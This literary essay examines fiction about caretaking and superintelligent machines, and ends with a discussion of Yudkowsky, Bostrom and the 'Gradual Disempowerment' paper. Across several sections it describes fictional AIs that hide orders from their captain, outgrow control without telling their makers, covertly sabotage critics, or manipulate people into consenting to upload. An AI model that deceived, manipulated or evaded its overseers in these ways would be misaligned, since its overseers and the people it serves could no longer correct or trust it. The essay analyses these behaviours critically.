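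Williamson's own account supports the kinder view more than the plot does. When McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, asked where the story came from, Williamson began with the atomic bomb. He had written the story just after the war, feeling that inventions made with the best intentions might prove disastrous in the long run. The plot grew from an abandoned fragment about an astronaut and a robot that gravity, heat and radiation couldn't hurt. In his notes, he gave the theme as "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive".

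Much later he saw another source. He had spent his first three years on a remote ranch in Mexico, in a house with a mud floor where scorpions crawled, and his frightened mother kept him too long in a crib his father had built. He believed this had left him with a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection" from people he couldn't hate because he loved them.

He said this in hindsight, about years he can hardly have remembered, and after about two years of psychoanalysis. The bomb is the safer guide to what he meant to write in 1947. The crib is still a good comparison, because the scorpions were a real danger and his mother loved him. She was sensible to keep a baby off that floor, but wrong to leave him in the crib when he needed to crawl. The humanoids don't understand that anyone might outgrow their care.

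Williamson told Tibbetts, in *Wonder's Child*, that the humanoids were also a sort of metaphor for a society that becomes mechanised and increasingly limits the individual. The editor Martin H. Greenberg, quoted in Tangent Online's *Dimension X*, likewise connected the story to Williamson's long interest in "freedom vs. social control". The story's warning is harder to answer when applied to governments and employers, because nobody can fix a society by rewording a nine-word directive.

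### What Campbell changed

In a common account of the sequel, *The Humanoids*, John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, got Williamson to have human psychic powers defeat the robots. Williamson confirmed most of what this account says about Campbell. He wrote the first story without consulting Campbell, who accepted it and wanted a sequel. According to the interview with McCaffery, Campbell came up with the idea for the novel's conclusion and sent Williamson to the work of Joseph Rhine, who was testing people for telepathy and similar powers at Duke University. Williamson read a couple of Rhine's books and was halfway persuaded for a few days.

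The suggestion was typical of Campbell. Reactor's *five sf stories built around the dubious concept of psionics* cites a critic's page counts for two 1957 issues of his magazine. Material about psychic powers took up about two fifths of the contents by one count and half by another.

The defeat of the robots is much more doubtful. Williamson had planned for the humanoids to learn the psychic powers and brainwash everyone, and to tell the end of the novel from the viewpoint of people who sincerely but wrongly believed they were happy. In the published book, the scientist who has fought the humanoids ends up content, and the humanoids prepare to take their service to other galaxies. Readers can't be sure whether he has learned something or the machines have altered his mind. Williamson saw reviews in around fifty newspapers, and no two agreed about the ending. He told Tibbetts that he had made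 the same point "more effectively" in the shorter story.

Williamson's original plan, in which the humanoids would acquire psychic powers themselves, was also more logical. Such powers would give humans a talent that the machine lacks, like the gift for guessing that Banks gave his Referers and later regretted. But a machine that never sleeps would presumably study the talent and copy it.

### The passengers of the Axiom

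Andrew Stanton's *WALL-E* opens in 2805 on an Earth covered in rubbish. Seven hundred years earlier, Buy n Large, a company that ran almost everything, sent the population away on luxury spaceships, promising a five-year cruise while its robots cleaned up. On the largest ship, the Axiom, the passengers' descendants lie in floating chairs with screens in front of their faces and drink their meals from cups. They are so fat and weak that a man who falls out of his chair has to wait for a robot to lift him back. Robots also raise the babies. The captain reads the morning announcements and leaves the rest of his job to an autopilot called Auto.

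A probe named EVE then brings a living plant from Earth, which is the signal for the ship to go home. Auto tries to get rid of it because in 2110 the head of the company decided that the clean-up was hopeless and secretly ordered the autopilots never to return. The captain argues that the plant proves the order is out of date, but Auto refuses to listen. During the struggle the captain hauls himself to his feet and switches Auto off. The ship lands, and the passengers walk out and start planting.

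Little in *WALL-E* would be frightening if the ship gave everybody an hour's exercise a day and Auto, the autopilot, brought the plant straight to the captain. The order never to return to Earth was reasonable when the company gave it. It went wrong because nobody alive could cancel it, and because Auto hid it from the captain, the one person who might have objected. An autopilot meant to serve the passengers' good would have checked now and then whether Earth had recovered, told them what it found and asked what they wanted to do.

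Life on the ship in *WALL-E* resembles a very long cruise, and people pay for cruises. The strongest remaining complaint against it is that the passengers have stopped noticing things. A passenger named Mary discovers that the ship has a pool only after WALL-E, a small rubbish-compacting robot, accidentally knocks out her screen. Her trouble is closer to Vashti's in "The Machine Stops" than to Underhill's in "With Folded Hands", since nobody keeps her from swimming. The captain could easily help her by mentioning the pool in the morning announcements.

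### Who made the passengers fat

The film's portrayal of its passengers' bodies drew the sharpest criticism. Daniel Engber, writing in *Slate* in 2008, objected that it treated obesity as another symptom of the greed that had buried the planet, although body weight depends heavily on genes. Disabled critics criticized the climax, in which a man proves his humanity by getting out of a mobility chair and standing up. This is unkind to viewers who use such chairs and run their own lives.

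Stanton answered that he had the effects of long spaceflight in mind. Astronauts lose bone and muscle in weightlessness. In early versions the passengers were boneless, jelly-like aliens, and he later thought of them as enormous babies who had never needed to grow up.

Defenders of the film also point out that it blames the company, Buy n Large. The company ruined the Earth, built the ship, and wrote both the order and the nursery lessons, in which B stands for its own name. When an advertisement announces that blue is the new red, everyone's clothes turn from red to blue at once. The passengers have known nothing else, but they turn out to be curious and kind once somebody interrupts them. Mary and a man called John, who meet by accident, work together to save a pile of sliding babies.

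This reply works for the question of guilt, though a small joke weakens it. A recorded message from the company tells the captain that a few laps of the ship's jogging track will fix any slight bone loss, and he is astonished to learn that the ship has one. The company did provide for the passengers' health, but it also surrounded them with chairs and advertisements for seven hundred years.

The reply doesn't address the complaint about how the passengers are depicted. Whoever is to blame, Stanton used fat bodies as the visible sign that something had gone wrong, and many viewers laughed at them. If the passengers had been slim, with the same screens and the same idle captain, he would have had to show the harm another way. That might have been harder, because a fit person watching television in comfort all day looks much like someone on holiday.

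### Ways out

The people in Forster's "The Machine Stops" could have lived on the surface all along, once they got used to it. The survivors come from among the people the Machine expelled or failed to catch. Kuno's climb shows the reader that the surface is habitable, but it saves nobody, since the Machine breaks down by itself and most of humanity dies with it.

Williamson leaves his characters no way to escape the humanoids. The beam fails, the humanoids control every car and door, and they are on their way to every inhabited planet. Underhill can only choose to lie about being happy. Williamson told McCaffery that *Star Trek* once bought the story and that he worked on the script for a long time before somebody at the network turned it down. He didn't say why. The story would have been an awkward fit for the series, because Captain Kirk usually wins. In "The Return of the Archons", he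 needs only a short speech to destroy a machine that looks after a whole planet.

The passengers of the Axiom have the easiest escape, because Auto, which has run the ship for seven centuries, has an off switch on its casing. Sledge took great trouble to build the humanoids without one.

A human's rebellion against a caretaking machine is heroic only if the machine is doing something bad enough to justify it. If Auto, the autopilot in *WALL-E*, had kept everyone healthy and been right that Earth was still poisonous, the captain would have killed all his passengers by switching it off and flying home. A writer who wants an escape therefore has a strong reason to add decay, violence or a foolish order to the care. Williamson's "With Folded Hands" allows no escape, but it still needed the brain surgery, or Underhill's despair would have seemed childish. Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950),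 in which machines quietly run the world's economy, has no such feature, but the people who defy the machines in that story fail.

The passengers in *WALL-E* return to Earth with their machines, and without them the landing would be a disaster. They have never cooked or dug, and the captain promises the children that they will grow pizza plants. Drawings in the closing credits show robots digging wells, ploughing and fishing beside the people, who gradually get thinner and learn to do more of the work themselves.

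## Stories that let the machine use its full powers

Auto loses to the captain of the Axiom because the captain can reach its off switch. A few writers have tried to show machines at full strength, which nobody could switch off or outwit. Some make the superhuman mind a speaking character. Others keep it in the background but let it do everything it can, and must then look for something the human characters can still do.

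### Golem's lectures

Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude* is a collection of introductions to imaginary books. For the longest piece, "Golem XIV", he also wrote part of the book itself. In the story, the United States spends $276 billion on computers to plan its wars. One of them, Golem XII, refuses to work with a general after estimating his intelligence. Golem XIV announces that it has no interest in American supremacy. The Pentagon eventually lends it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to invited scholars about humanity and about itself.

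Lem suggests the machine's superiority mainly through the documents around the lectures. In a foreword, Irving Creve, a scientist who works with Golem, explains that he left out most of its remarks, many because nobody alive could understand them. Instructions for visitors describe an indicator that shows how much of Golem is taking part in the conversation, usually between a hundredth and a tenth. A mock encyclopedia entry elsewhere in the collection prints a sentence in Golem's preferred language that would take 135 years, plus or minus four, to say in ours.

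Golem also thinks much faster than a human, up to 400,000 times faster according to Creve and more than a million times faster according to the instructions, which add that it can compose an hour's speech in a few seconds. At a million times human speed, three seconds would feel like about five weeks, so either Lem didn't work out the figures or he meant Golem to prepare at length.

The lectures are brilliant, rude and mostly possible to follow. In a note on his official website, Lem explained that he wanted Golem to think slightly beyond the limits of human thought, but that its opinions were mostly his own, with more emphasis and pathos. (He didn't share its view that human emotions are redundant.) One opinion they shared is that individual creatures serve only to amplify their genetic code, which Lem pointed out he had published three years before Richard Dawkins. The idea was within human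 reach, since Dawkins explained a similar one to a wide public in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Lem could take readers only as far as he could think himself, and he relied on Creve's foreword to persuade them that the machine goes further.

Golem often sounds human. When a committee of Congress investigates how Golem outgrew its makers' control without telling them, Golem compares itself to Daedalus, who didn't tell King Minos about certain properties of feathers and wax. Lem cleverly excuses such lines by having Creve explain that Golem has no feelings and imitates them because people then understand it more accurately.

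Golem is the protagonist, and its lectures put almost nothing at stake for anyone else. Lem saved the plot for an afterword by Creve's colleague Richard Popp, who describes a terrorist group that tries to blow up Golem and another computer, Honest Annie. The terrorists suffer one accident after another, until an explosion kills four of them. Popp suspects Annie, which stopped answering people long ago and, he thinks, regards them roughly as he regards flies. A few hours after one of Golem's lectures, both machines go silent for good. Popp believes the lecture was a farewell, and that Golem had given up on helping creatures who resist help. He can't prove it, and most people soon forget that Golem existed.

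A reader could doubt that Golem is benevolent. It does not harm people, but it does very little for them. Creve does not see it as a kindly guardian at all, and Golem rejects forcing people into an ideal order only because it thinks force is as senseless there as in geometry.

### Ships that gossip

In *Excession*, Banks tells much of the story through messages between superintelligences. A black sphere appears in space, and none of the Culture's ships can find out what it is. The Minds that manage the response, known as the Interesting Time Gang, write to each other about what to do. The closest thing to a protagonist is the Sleeper Service, a ship with a reputation for eccentricity that turns out to have a huge fleet of its own.

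Fetlińska collected the ways Banks suggested how far the novel's machines exceed people. One drone checks all its systems, scans its surroundings and reflects on its situation in less than two seconds, which Banks describes over about three pages. Another drone experiences a month as a series of life sentences. The ships choose names such as "I Blame Your Mother" and "Serious Callers Only". In their spare time, the Minds invent universes with different physical laws and play in them. They call this Infinite Fun. Banks wrote that it was far beyond human understanding, so he didn't have to describe a game in detail.

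In conversation, the same Minds are easy to recognise as people. Fetlińska found them frightened, proud, angry and hurt. They gossip about their former passengers' careers and love affairs, and ships that are tired of exchanging the equivalent of letters travel together for company. When Dajeil, the woman living on the Sleeper Service, refuses to see the lover the ship has brought to her, the ship's avatar cries that it did all this for her, then pulls up its feet and hugs its legs.

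The feelings that make the Minds look after people also make the book readable, and nothing in the novel shows which purpose came first. On the page, Banks mostly depicts the weaker of Vinge's two kinds of superhumanity, a human sort of mind running very fast, and he keeps anything stronger inside Infinite Fun.

He also solved the plot problem in an unusual way, by making the sphere more powerful than the Minds. They can't force it to explain itself, so they disagree, scheme and make mistakes, as humans do in other stories. The war with the Affront is dangerous, but mainly for the Affront. At the end the sphere leaves, and a short epilogue reveals that it had been assessing the local civilisations and judged them unready for contact, much as Starfleet judges planets without faster-than-light travel.

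### Asimov's two computers

Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) takes place after four great computers, the Machines, have taken over planning the world economy. They obey a version of his Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. There is no unemployment, overproduction or war. Then small things go wrong. World Steel overproduces by twenty thousand tons, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and a food plant in Tientsin lays people off.

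Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, tours the four regions and finds that people connected with the setbacks belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He concludes that they are sabotaging the economy by ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he wants to outlaw the society. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, explains that the Machines expect disobedience and allow for it, so the errors must be deliberate. The Machines do just enough damage to strip their opponents of influence, because they have concluded that humanity would suffer without them. They don't admit it, because the truth would hurt people's pride.

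Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, since all conflicts can now be avoided. The story ends without anyone doing anything about it.

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", Susan Calvin and Stephen Byerley act as detectives. Most suspense is about what will happen, but Asimov makes readers wonder what has already happened, and a person can solve that kind of puzzle even if the answer changes nothing. In an earlier story, "Evidence", Byerley may himself be a robot, which makes his role as a detective a joke on humans. Calvin's calm is harder to accept than her reasoning, because the Machines secretly steer people and punish critics, who have no way to appeal. She trusts the Machines because she knows how they were built, but most citizens don't have that knowledge.

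In "The Last Question" (1956), two slightly drunk technicians ask a giant computer, Multivac, to settle a five-dollar bet about whether anyone can reverse entropy, the running-down of the universe that will eventually put out every star. It replies that it has insufficient data for a meaningful answer. Over trillions of years, people spread through the galaxies and become immortal, and they keep asking ever greater successors of Multivac the same question and getting the same answer. Finally, human minds merge with the computer one by one and the universe dies, leaving the computer with only the question. It works out how to reverse entropy, finds nobody to tell and decides to demonstrate the answer by saying, "Let there be light!"

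In Asimov's "The Last Question," the computer outlives every other character, and Asimov didn't limit its abilities to give the humans more to do. He picked a problem so large that even a growing superintelligence needs the whole lifetime of the universe to solve it. The people matter less and less. The first two have ordinary names, later ones have codes such as VJ-23X, and the last is a single mind called Man. They contribute the question, which a computer of that size could presumably have thought of itself. Still, a human worried enough to ask it, and the machine goes on existing only because it hasn't answered him.

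### When every danger is gone

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and published online in 2002, a programmer named Lawrence builds an AI that follows Asimov's Three Laws. The AI discovers how to change matter at will, saves everyone who is dying, and then moves humanity into a simulated world where it can prevent all harm. FictionDB describes the result as immortality for everybody and the instant fulfilment of every stated desire. TV Tropes, a website that catalogues storytelling devices, says this future has no war, famine or sickness, and ends its list with "nothing to do".

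The heroine is Caroline, an old woman whom the machine saved from cancer, to her annoyance. She is the thirty-seventh oldest person alive, and because nobody dies any more, she always will be. She becomes famous for violent games in which people die horribly and Prime Intellect restores them. These games are the nearest thing to danger that the machine will allow. Williams describes them in such graphic detail that many readers will not want to finish the first chapter.

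The stakes are first whether such a life can mean anything, then whether it should continue. Caroline tracks Lawrence down, and they argue with Prime Intellect until it collapses. They wake up on an Earth without other people, raise a family with stone-age tools, and grow old.

Williams let his machine do almost everything, then gave two humans the most important decision in history. The decision is disturbing because billions of people live in the simulated world that Caroline hates, and she asks none of them. Like Captain Kirk, she wins by talking, in her case by pointing out a contradiction in the machine's laws. A superintelligence that understood its own laws would probably have noticed the contradiction before she did.

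Williams also seems to have had doubts about the outcome. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, Williams described a sequel that starts from the assumption that everybody wakes up in the simulated world at the end of the last chapter. Two new characters would succeed where Caroline and Lawrence "failed". Williams reported on the home page of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* that the sequel was about half complete.

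In *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), by a writer who calls himself Iceman, the toy company Hasbro wants an online game based on its cartoon series *My Little Pony*. A programmer named Hanna builds an AI, CelestAI, to play the cartoon's ruler, Princess Celestia. According to TV Tropes' page on *Friendship is Optimal*, Hanna gives CelestAI a single drive, "to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies", and it needs people's consent. Satisfying people's values means giving them what they really care about, which could include hard work or a difficult puzzle, but they have to get it as cartoon ponies, among pony friends.

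CelestAI soon learns to copy human minds into the game, which destroys the original brain. The story follows Hanna, a gamer who becomes one of the first to move in, and other people whom the AI wins over. Their lives in the game are mostly happy, with suitable friends and interesting work. Outside, society falls apart as more people leave. In the end CelestAI turns the Earth and then distant planets into more computing power, and it has no reason to spare alien civilisations because Hanna's definition covers only humans.

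CelestAI needs people's consent before she uploads them, so each person's choice matters, at least in principle, and a few hold out for years. But the rule barely limits how she may get that consent. TV Tropes notes that she thinks far faster than any human, understands psychology, and could arrange events so that almost anyone would say yes, as she does with a man called Lars. People are free to refuse, but she has years to make refusing unpleasant. A lonely person may discover that his friends have all left for the game and that life outside has become miserable.

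Readers disagree about how bad this ending is. According to TV Tropes, some people needed to be told that the story is cosmic horror and not wish-fulfilment. The confusion is understandable, since most of the human characters get what they want and nothing hurts them afterwards. A post on the forum of another science fiction setting, also called *Friendship is Optimal*, called these humans "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky" compared with others who might experiment with such machines. The strongest evidence for the horror reading is the aliens, who lose everything because Hanna wrote one definition too narrowly.

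### What people can still do

Calvin works out what the Machines are doing because Asimov gave them a plan that a clever person can reconstruct from four interviews. Popp, trying to understand Golem, has only hints and an electricity meter that recorded a surge at ten past two in the morning, and he remains uncertain, as one would expect of someone studying a much greater mind. Both learn something important by the end, which is enough for a story even if they can't use what they learn.

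Love also has a place in these stories, though it can be somewhat embarrassing. Creve is grateful to Golem for some of the brightest moments of his life, although he knows how little his gratitude means to it. Popp writes that a handful of people felt Golem's departure as "intellectual orphanhood". In *Excession*, it is the machine that loves too much. The Sleeper Service wants two unhappy people to forgive each other, but for all its power it can only get them onto the same ship.

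A character's refusal matters most when the machine cares about the reasons behind it. Refusing works better for Dajeil than for the people CelestAI wants to upload, because the Sleeper Service wants her to reconcile willingly and can't achieve that by wearing her down. CelestAI only needs people to agree, whatever their reasons.

People can also choose how to live, even when the machine could choose better for them. In Williams's novel, Caroline chooses an especially ugly life, and in the game a pony might spend a century learning the violin. These choices matter a great deal to the people who make them. Such a choice can be enough for a novel, as Le Guin's argument against reducing stories to conflict would suggest, but not for a thriller.

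### The price in suspense and readers

Banks knew that a caring machine makes it hard for a storyteller to put characters in danger. Leach (2018), in *Iain M. Banks*, quotes a passage from *The Player of Games* about the terminals that citizens carry. If someone falls off a cliff, the terminal can relay the scream in time for a drone to catch him. Stories told in the Culture in which things go wrong therefore usually begin with somebody losing his terminal or leaving it behind.

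Most of the writers in this section also brought back some limit. Golem leaves, Banks's Minds meet something greater than themselves, Prime Intellect has laws that a human can turn against it, and CelestAI has to ask permission. In *Always Say No*, another writer's story set in Iceman's world, CelestAI also needs a human agent. According to TV Tropes, she enlists a former soldier to reach people who are willing to upload. "The Evitable Conflict" and "The Last Question" come closest to doing without such limits, and both are short. A reader will follow a puzzle or a single question for twenty or thirty pages without minding that nobody is in danger, but it would be much harder to hold their interest this way for four hundred.

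These works have found readers, though the more uncompromising ones have found fewer. *Excession*, which has a war and a love affair, won a British Science Fiction Award, as Norman noted, and Asimov called "The Last Question" his favourite among his own stories. "Golem XIV" is mostly lectures, and about 1,500 people on Goodreads want to read it, although Lem's books as a whole have sold more than 27 million copies, according to the same page. About 9,700 want to read *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. These Goodreads counts are rough, and the one for "Golem XIV" is probably too low because English readers mostly know the piece as part of *Imaginary Magnitude*.

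Williams and Iceman both reached their readers by putting their work online for free. According to the page *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Williams claims he never seriously tried to publish the book, while according to another account, he made numerous attempts. His case therefore doesn't clearly show that publishers were uninterested in novels without danger, and they could also have objected to the book's violence and sex. Once the novel was online, he received hundreds of emails about it within a few months.

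## Whether people would want to remain the main characters

A novel about a perfectly safe world can bore readers, who can then put it down. It isn't obvious whether that world would also bore the people who have to live in it, for about four centuries in the Culture's case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who hoped to see a friendly superintelligence built, argued in *Amputation of Destiny* that people need a world where their own choices still count, and that the Culture doesn't give them one. The essay is part of a series on what would make a future worth living in.

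### The lion and the children

Yudkowsky started from a passage in *Consider Phlebas*. The Culture can satisfy every desire of its citizens except "the urge not to feel useless", and the only justification for their easy lives is the good it does for other civilisations.

He began with some smaller complaints. The Culture's games are complicated but have no lasting consequences for the players. When someone asks a Mind how to get something, the Mind provides it, though it could have told him to work it out for himself. People also don't seem to get any cleverer in four hundred years.

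Yudkowsky's main complaint was about the Minds, and he explained it with C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe* (1950). Four children help free Narnia from a witch who has kept it in winter for a hundred years. But the lion Aslan gathers the army before the children reach him, and he defeats the witch. Yudkowsky thought the plot would make more sense without Aslan, because the children could then lead the army themselves.

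He was slightly unfair to Lewis. One of the children, Edmund, smashes the witch's wand, which saves the army from defeat before Aslan arrives. There is also a prophecy that her reign will end when four humans sit on four thrones. But the prophecy makes the children necessary just as the law makes the soldier Atkins necessary in Wright's trilogy. A rule requires them, and any four children would have done.

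Yudkowsky then asked his readers whether they wouldn't prefer to have the Culture's technology, wealth, freedom and long lives without any Minds to take over the role of main character. He anticipated the objection that you can't remove the Minds and keep the rest, and answered that this makes the Minds a necessary evil.

That conclusion is too quick. Most people would rather stay healthy without doctors, but they don't think doctors are evil. The thought experiment can show that living beside Minds has a downside, but not how large it is. One reader replied that the humans do need the Minds, because without them some ambitious person would eventually seize power and ruin the place for everyone else.

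### Good works

In Yudkowsky's view, the Minds don't need the humans, but "the humans need to be needed", and helping other civilisations can't meet that need. Rescuing people in danger can't give life a lasting meaning, because you do it as fast as you can and then you are finished. A good life in the Culture needs no further justification, and saving strangers wouldn't improve a bad one. The Minds could also do the work better and faster, so the humans are given roles only to make them feel useful.

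The first argument matters little in Banks's novels, because their galaxy still has plenty of victims to help. The second is harder to answer. If a volunteer at a soup kitchen learned that a machine could cook every meal in a minute, and that the manager let him chop onions only to keep his spirits up, he would probably go home.

Banks partly conceded this. He told Jude Roberts that the Culture at its worst resembles the lady of the manor taking baskets of bread to the villagers, but that this is "still better than nothing". That is a good defence from the point of view of the people being helped, but Yudkowsky was asking whether the helpers should need other people's hardship to feel that their own lives are worthwhile.

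### Two remedies and no ban

Yudkowsky suggested two remedies. Superintelligences could stay off the "local playing field", so that human-level people don't have to compete with them. Or whoever creates human-level people could give them emotions that let them live in the shadow of something greater without suffering. He raised the second option for people who don't exist yet, and thought that those already alive might prefer to remain the main characters for now, if they had the choice. This restriction is important because Williamson's humanoids change the emotions of living people until they stop minding.

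Neither remedy is a ban on superintelligence. Yudkowsky expected readers to accuse him of wanting one, and he denied it at length. He believed that minds far greater than his own already existed somewhere in a very large universe, and he hoped that people would grow into Minds themselves. He objected to one person or group creating new superhuman beings before everyone else had any say. He also still wanted a very powerful AI, but one without consciousness if possible, because creating a new kind of conscious being is a huge step that nobody can undo. (In 2023 he did call for a worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems, but that was because he expected them to kill everyone.)

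Removing the machine's consciousness would probably not help much. A machine with no inner life could still cure every disease and settle every war, leaving people as little to do as they would have under a Mind. Yudkowsky's plan therefore also requires the machine to let people solve some of their own problems, which makes the plan a kind of non-interference code.

### What his readers replied

Some readers discussed the idea that people could grow into Minds. Yudkowsky wanted this to happen at whatever pace was good for them, but one reader pointed out that somebody would want to do it immediately. If only one in a million of the eight billion people alive felt that way, there would soon be eight thousand new Minds, and everybody else would be overshadowed again. Yudkowsky answered that an AI in charge could separate the people who grew too fast, or run time at different speeds for different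 people so that nobody pulled ahead. A later commenter replied that people would care a lot about how fast they were running, and that society would splinter because they could no longer all talk to each other. The AI setting everyone's speed would also be far more important than any of the people.

A second reply is that whether to accept help depends on what is at stake. Suppose a friend offers a chess player the use of an engine, a program that plays much better than any human. In a casual game he should refuse, because he plays for the pleasure of finding the moves. But if a kidnapper will shoot a hostage unless he wins, he should let the engine choose every move. Yudkowsky would presumably agree, since he thought that rescue comes first. One of his readers made the same point by saying that people want to be responsible for their ultimate goals but still call a plumber when the tap breaks.

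Heroes of adventure stories usually decide whether a war, a plague or a tyranny ends, so other people's lives depend on what they do. Someone who refused a Mind's help with a plague so that he could remain the main character would be letting other people die for his sense of importance. Wanting to write your own music is much easier to defend. In *Look to Windward*, the composer Ziller asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as good as his, and it admits that it could. It compares him to a mountaineer, whose climb is still worth making although he could have flown to the top.

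A third reply is that most people have never been main characters. "I will not be the main character of the story anyway," one reader wrote, "so why should I care?" Billions of people have good lives without making decisions that historians record, and they would hardly notice if somebody cleverer took over the decisions presidents make.

That is a strong answer if Yudkowsky meant that each person has to be important. But he also asked whether "we" should remain the main characters, and people can care about what their group does without doing much of it themselves. Many people who have never stood for office would object if a foreign power took over their country, even if it governed well.

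Nobody in the discussion had evidence about how common this feeling is. One critic, whom Yudkowsky addressed as Robin (presumably the economist Robin Hanson), asked what the point was of hearing Yudkowsky's "wish lists". Yudkowsky replied that the only way he knew to argue about what is fun was to describe the pictures that give rise to his preferences.

### Banks would have moved in

Banks was open about how little the Minds need people. When asked to introduce the series in *In conversation with David Conyers* (Conyers, 2011), he repeated his line that humans are "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", but added that they "in a way" give the Minds a reason to live and something to do. He also thought a human captain giving orders to a ship's AI would be as comical as a flea bossing a human about.

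According to Conyers, Banks thought machines do everything better than humans "except be human", and perhaps have fun, so humans needn't bother to compete. Banks assumed people would go through a phase of trying out machine bodies and minds, find that purpose-built machines were always better at being machines, and mostly go back to being recognisably human. So growing into a Mind, or something like it, is possible in the Culture but out of fashion.

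Banks was still eager to live in the Culture. When CNN's Linnie Rawlinson interviewed him during the Lincoln Book Festival and asked whether he would like to live there (Hachette, *Iain Banks video interview on CNN.com*, 2008), he replied, "it's my secular heaven ... Yes, I would, absolutely" (quoted in the blog post *Would you like to live in the Culture?*, 2008). He gave the same answer in Time's *Iain Banks* and made exceptions for fascists, "power junkies" and people who sincerely think money matters more than happiness.

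Banks didn't picture himself as a hero in the Culture. He told Conyers that as a Culture citizen he would be slightly below average in intelligence, although he had a high opinion of his own cleverness. But in the CNN interview he said that the Culture was his own utopia, and admitted that he hadn't asked a cross-section of humanity about theirs.

Alan Jacobs suggested in The New Atlantis that people "of whom no stories can be told" aren't people in any sense we would recognise. On that view, a life that gives a writer no story is also lacking for the person living it. But a good life doesn't have to make a good story. An ordinary week in a happy family would make a dull novel, and we don't think less of the family for it. Jacobs's own examples also show that Culture citizens still have plenty to want. They scramble for concert tickets, and Gurgeh wants a woman who doesn't want him.

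### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how AI could go wrong, asked in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what people would live for if it went right. He imagined a "post-instrumental" world, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose and technology can also change human nature. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that older utopias were usually "shallow" by comparison, because they still had scarcity and sickness and only dealt with them better. Some of those older dreams have already come true. The Independent described a mythical land where the walls were made of sausages and cheese rained from the sky, and observed that a medieval peasant would think a full refrigerator and a food delivery app had achieved it.

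In a post-instrumental world, people would lose some of their reasons even for leisure. Someone who jogs to stay healthy could take a pill, and someone who studies a language could have it put straight into their brain. Technology that can rebuild the brain could also remove boredom fairly easily, so Bostrom also had to ask whether a life might lack purpose even if the person living it felt wonderful. Readers who shudder at Sledge after the humanoids operate on him already think that feeling wonderful isn't enough.

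Bostrom was fairly optimistic, partly because people can create purposes for themselves. An artificial purpose is a goal that someone adopts to have something to work towards, such as climbing Everest on foot. The rules require the person's own effort, so a machine can't reach the goal for them. Games already work like this, and a superintelligence could design very good ones. People in the Culture spend their time more or less this way, and Yudkowsky's complaint about games without consequences applies there too.

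Other purposes come from people wanting something from each other. If your grandmother wants a scarf you knitted, a better scarf from a machine won't do. In the free part of *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bi (2025) raised the case of a robot better than a human parent at everything from changing nappies to emotional support. Bostrom thought relationships were one of the more plausible places for purpose to survive. Even if the robot looked exactly like the parent and the child never noticed the swap, something valuable would be lost, because the child's relationship with that particular person would have ended.

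He also told Bi that people might go on wanting a human priest, prostitute or politician, even if a machine could do the job equally well. The politician is an odd example. Voters might well insist on electing a human, but if she always follows a superintelligence's advice, the machine is making the decisions.

Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), another review, doubts that purpose deserves this much attention. The reviewer found Bostrom's brief remark that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose stronger than his main arguments. Bostrom's worry may be typical of academics in rich Western societies, and someone who lived for millions of years would probably change their mind about it more than once. The same doubt applies to Yudkowsky, because the need to be needed might be common to all humans or might be strongest among people who grew up being told to make something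 of themselves.

### Being needed as protection

So far the argument has been about whether unneeded people could have meaningful lives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that they would also be in danger, even if no machine rebelled or seized power.

Kulveit and colleagues started by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. They thought this was mainly because these systems depend on human work and thought, though people also steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Most people have money to buy coffee because somebody needs their work. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate its citizens and listen to them.

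If AI does the work more cheaply, businesses and governments need people less and have weaker reasons to serve them. A state that taxes AI companies has little incentive to represent its citizens. These changes reinforce each other, because companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Firms and officials who insist on keeping humans involved would lose out to those who don't.

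In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues described, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. They compared this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than before, thanks to modern tools, but marginal within modern states. In the more severe outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is very wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues added that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

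Some countries already raise much of their revenue without taxing their citizens' work. Saudi Arabia relies largely on oil and holds no national elections. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a democracy long before it found any and has remained one. This suggests that people who secure their rights while they are still needed may be able to keep those rights afterwards. But Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs its citizens' work for almost everything else.

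The forecast also depends on continued AI progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Progress might stall, because households that had lost their wages would buy less, and companies might then have less money for new AI.

The Culture is a hard case for Kulveit's argument. Its people have been economically useless for thousands of years, yet they live extremely well because the Minds are fond of them. A superintelligence that cares about people doesn't need an incentive to feed them. But its affection is then their only protection, and if it faded they would have nothing to bargain with.

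### Three ways to matter

People who say they want to matter may mean that they want to change history, to be important to other people, or to control their own lives. A person can have one of these without the others. In Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh brings down an empire after a drone blackmails him into going there, so he changes history but has little control over his own life. A woman bringing up a child on one of the Culture's Orbitals could matter to the child and live as she likes without affecting the Culture's history.

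| Device | Mattering to history | Mattering to other people | Control over one's own life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained limit | Protected, mostly for the heroes | Hardly affected | The machine takes none away |
| Need for human agents | Protected for a few agents | Protected when the mission depends on a friendship | Often lost, since the machine may deceive or blackmail the agent |
| Self-restraint | Protected | Hardly affected | Protected from the machine, but not from tyrants or disease |
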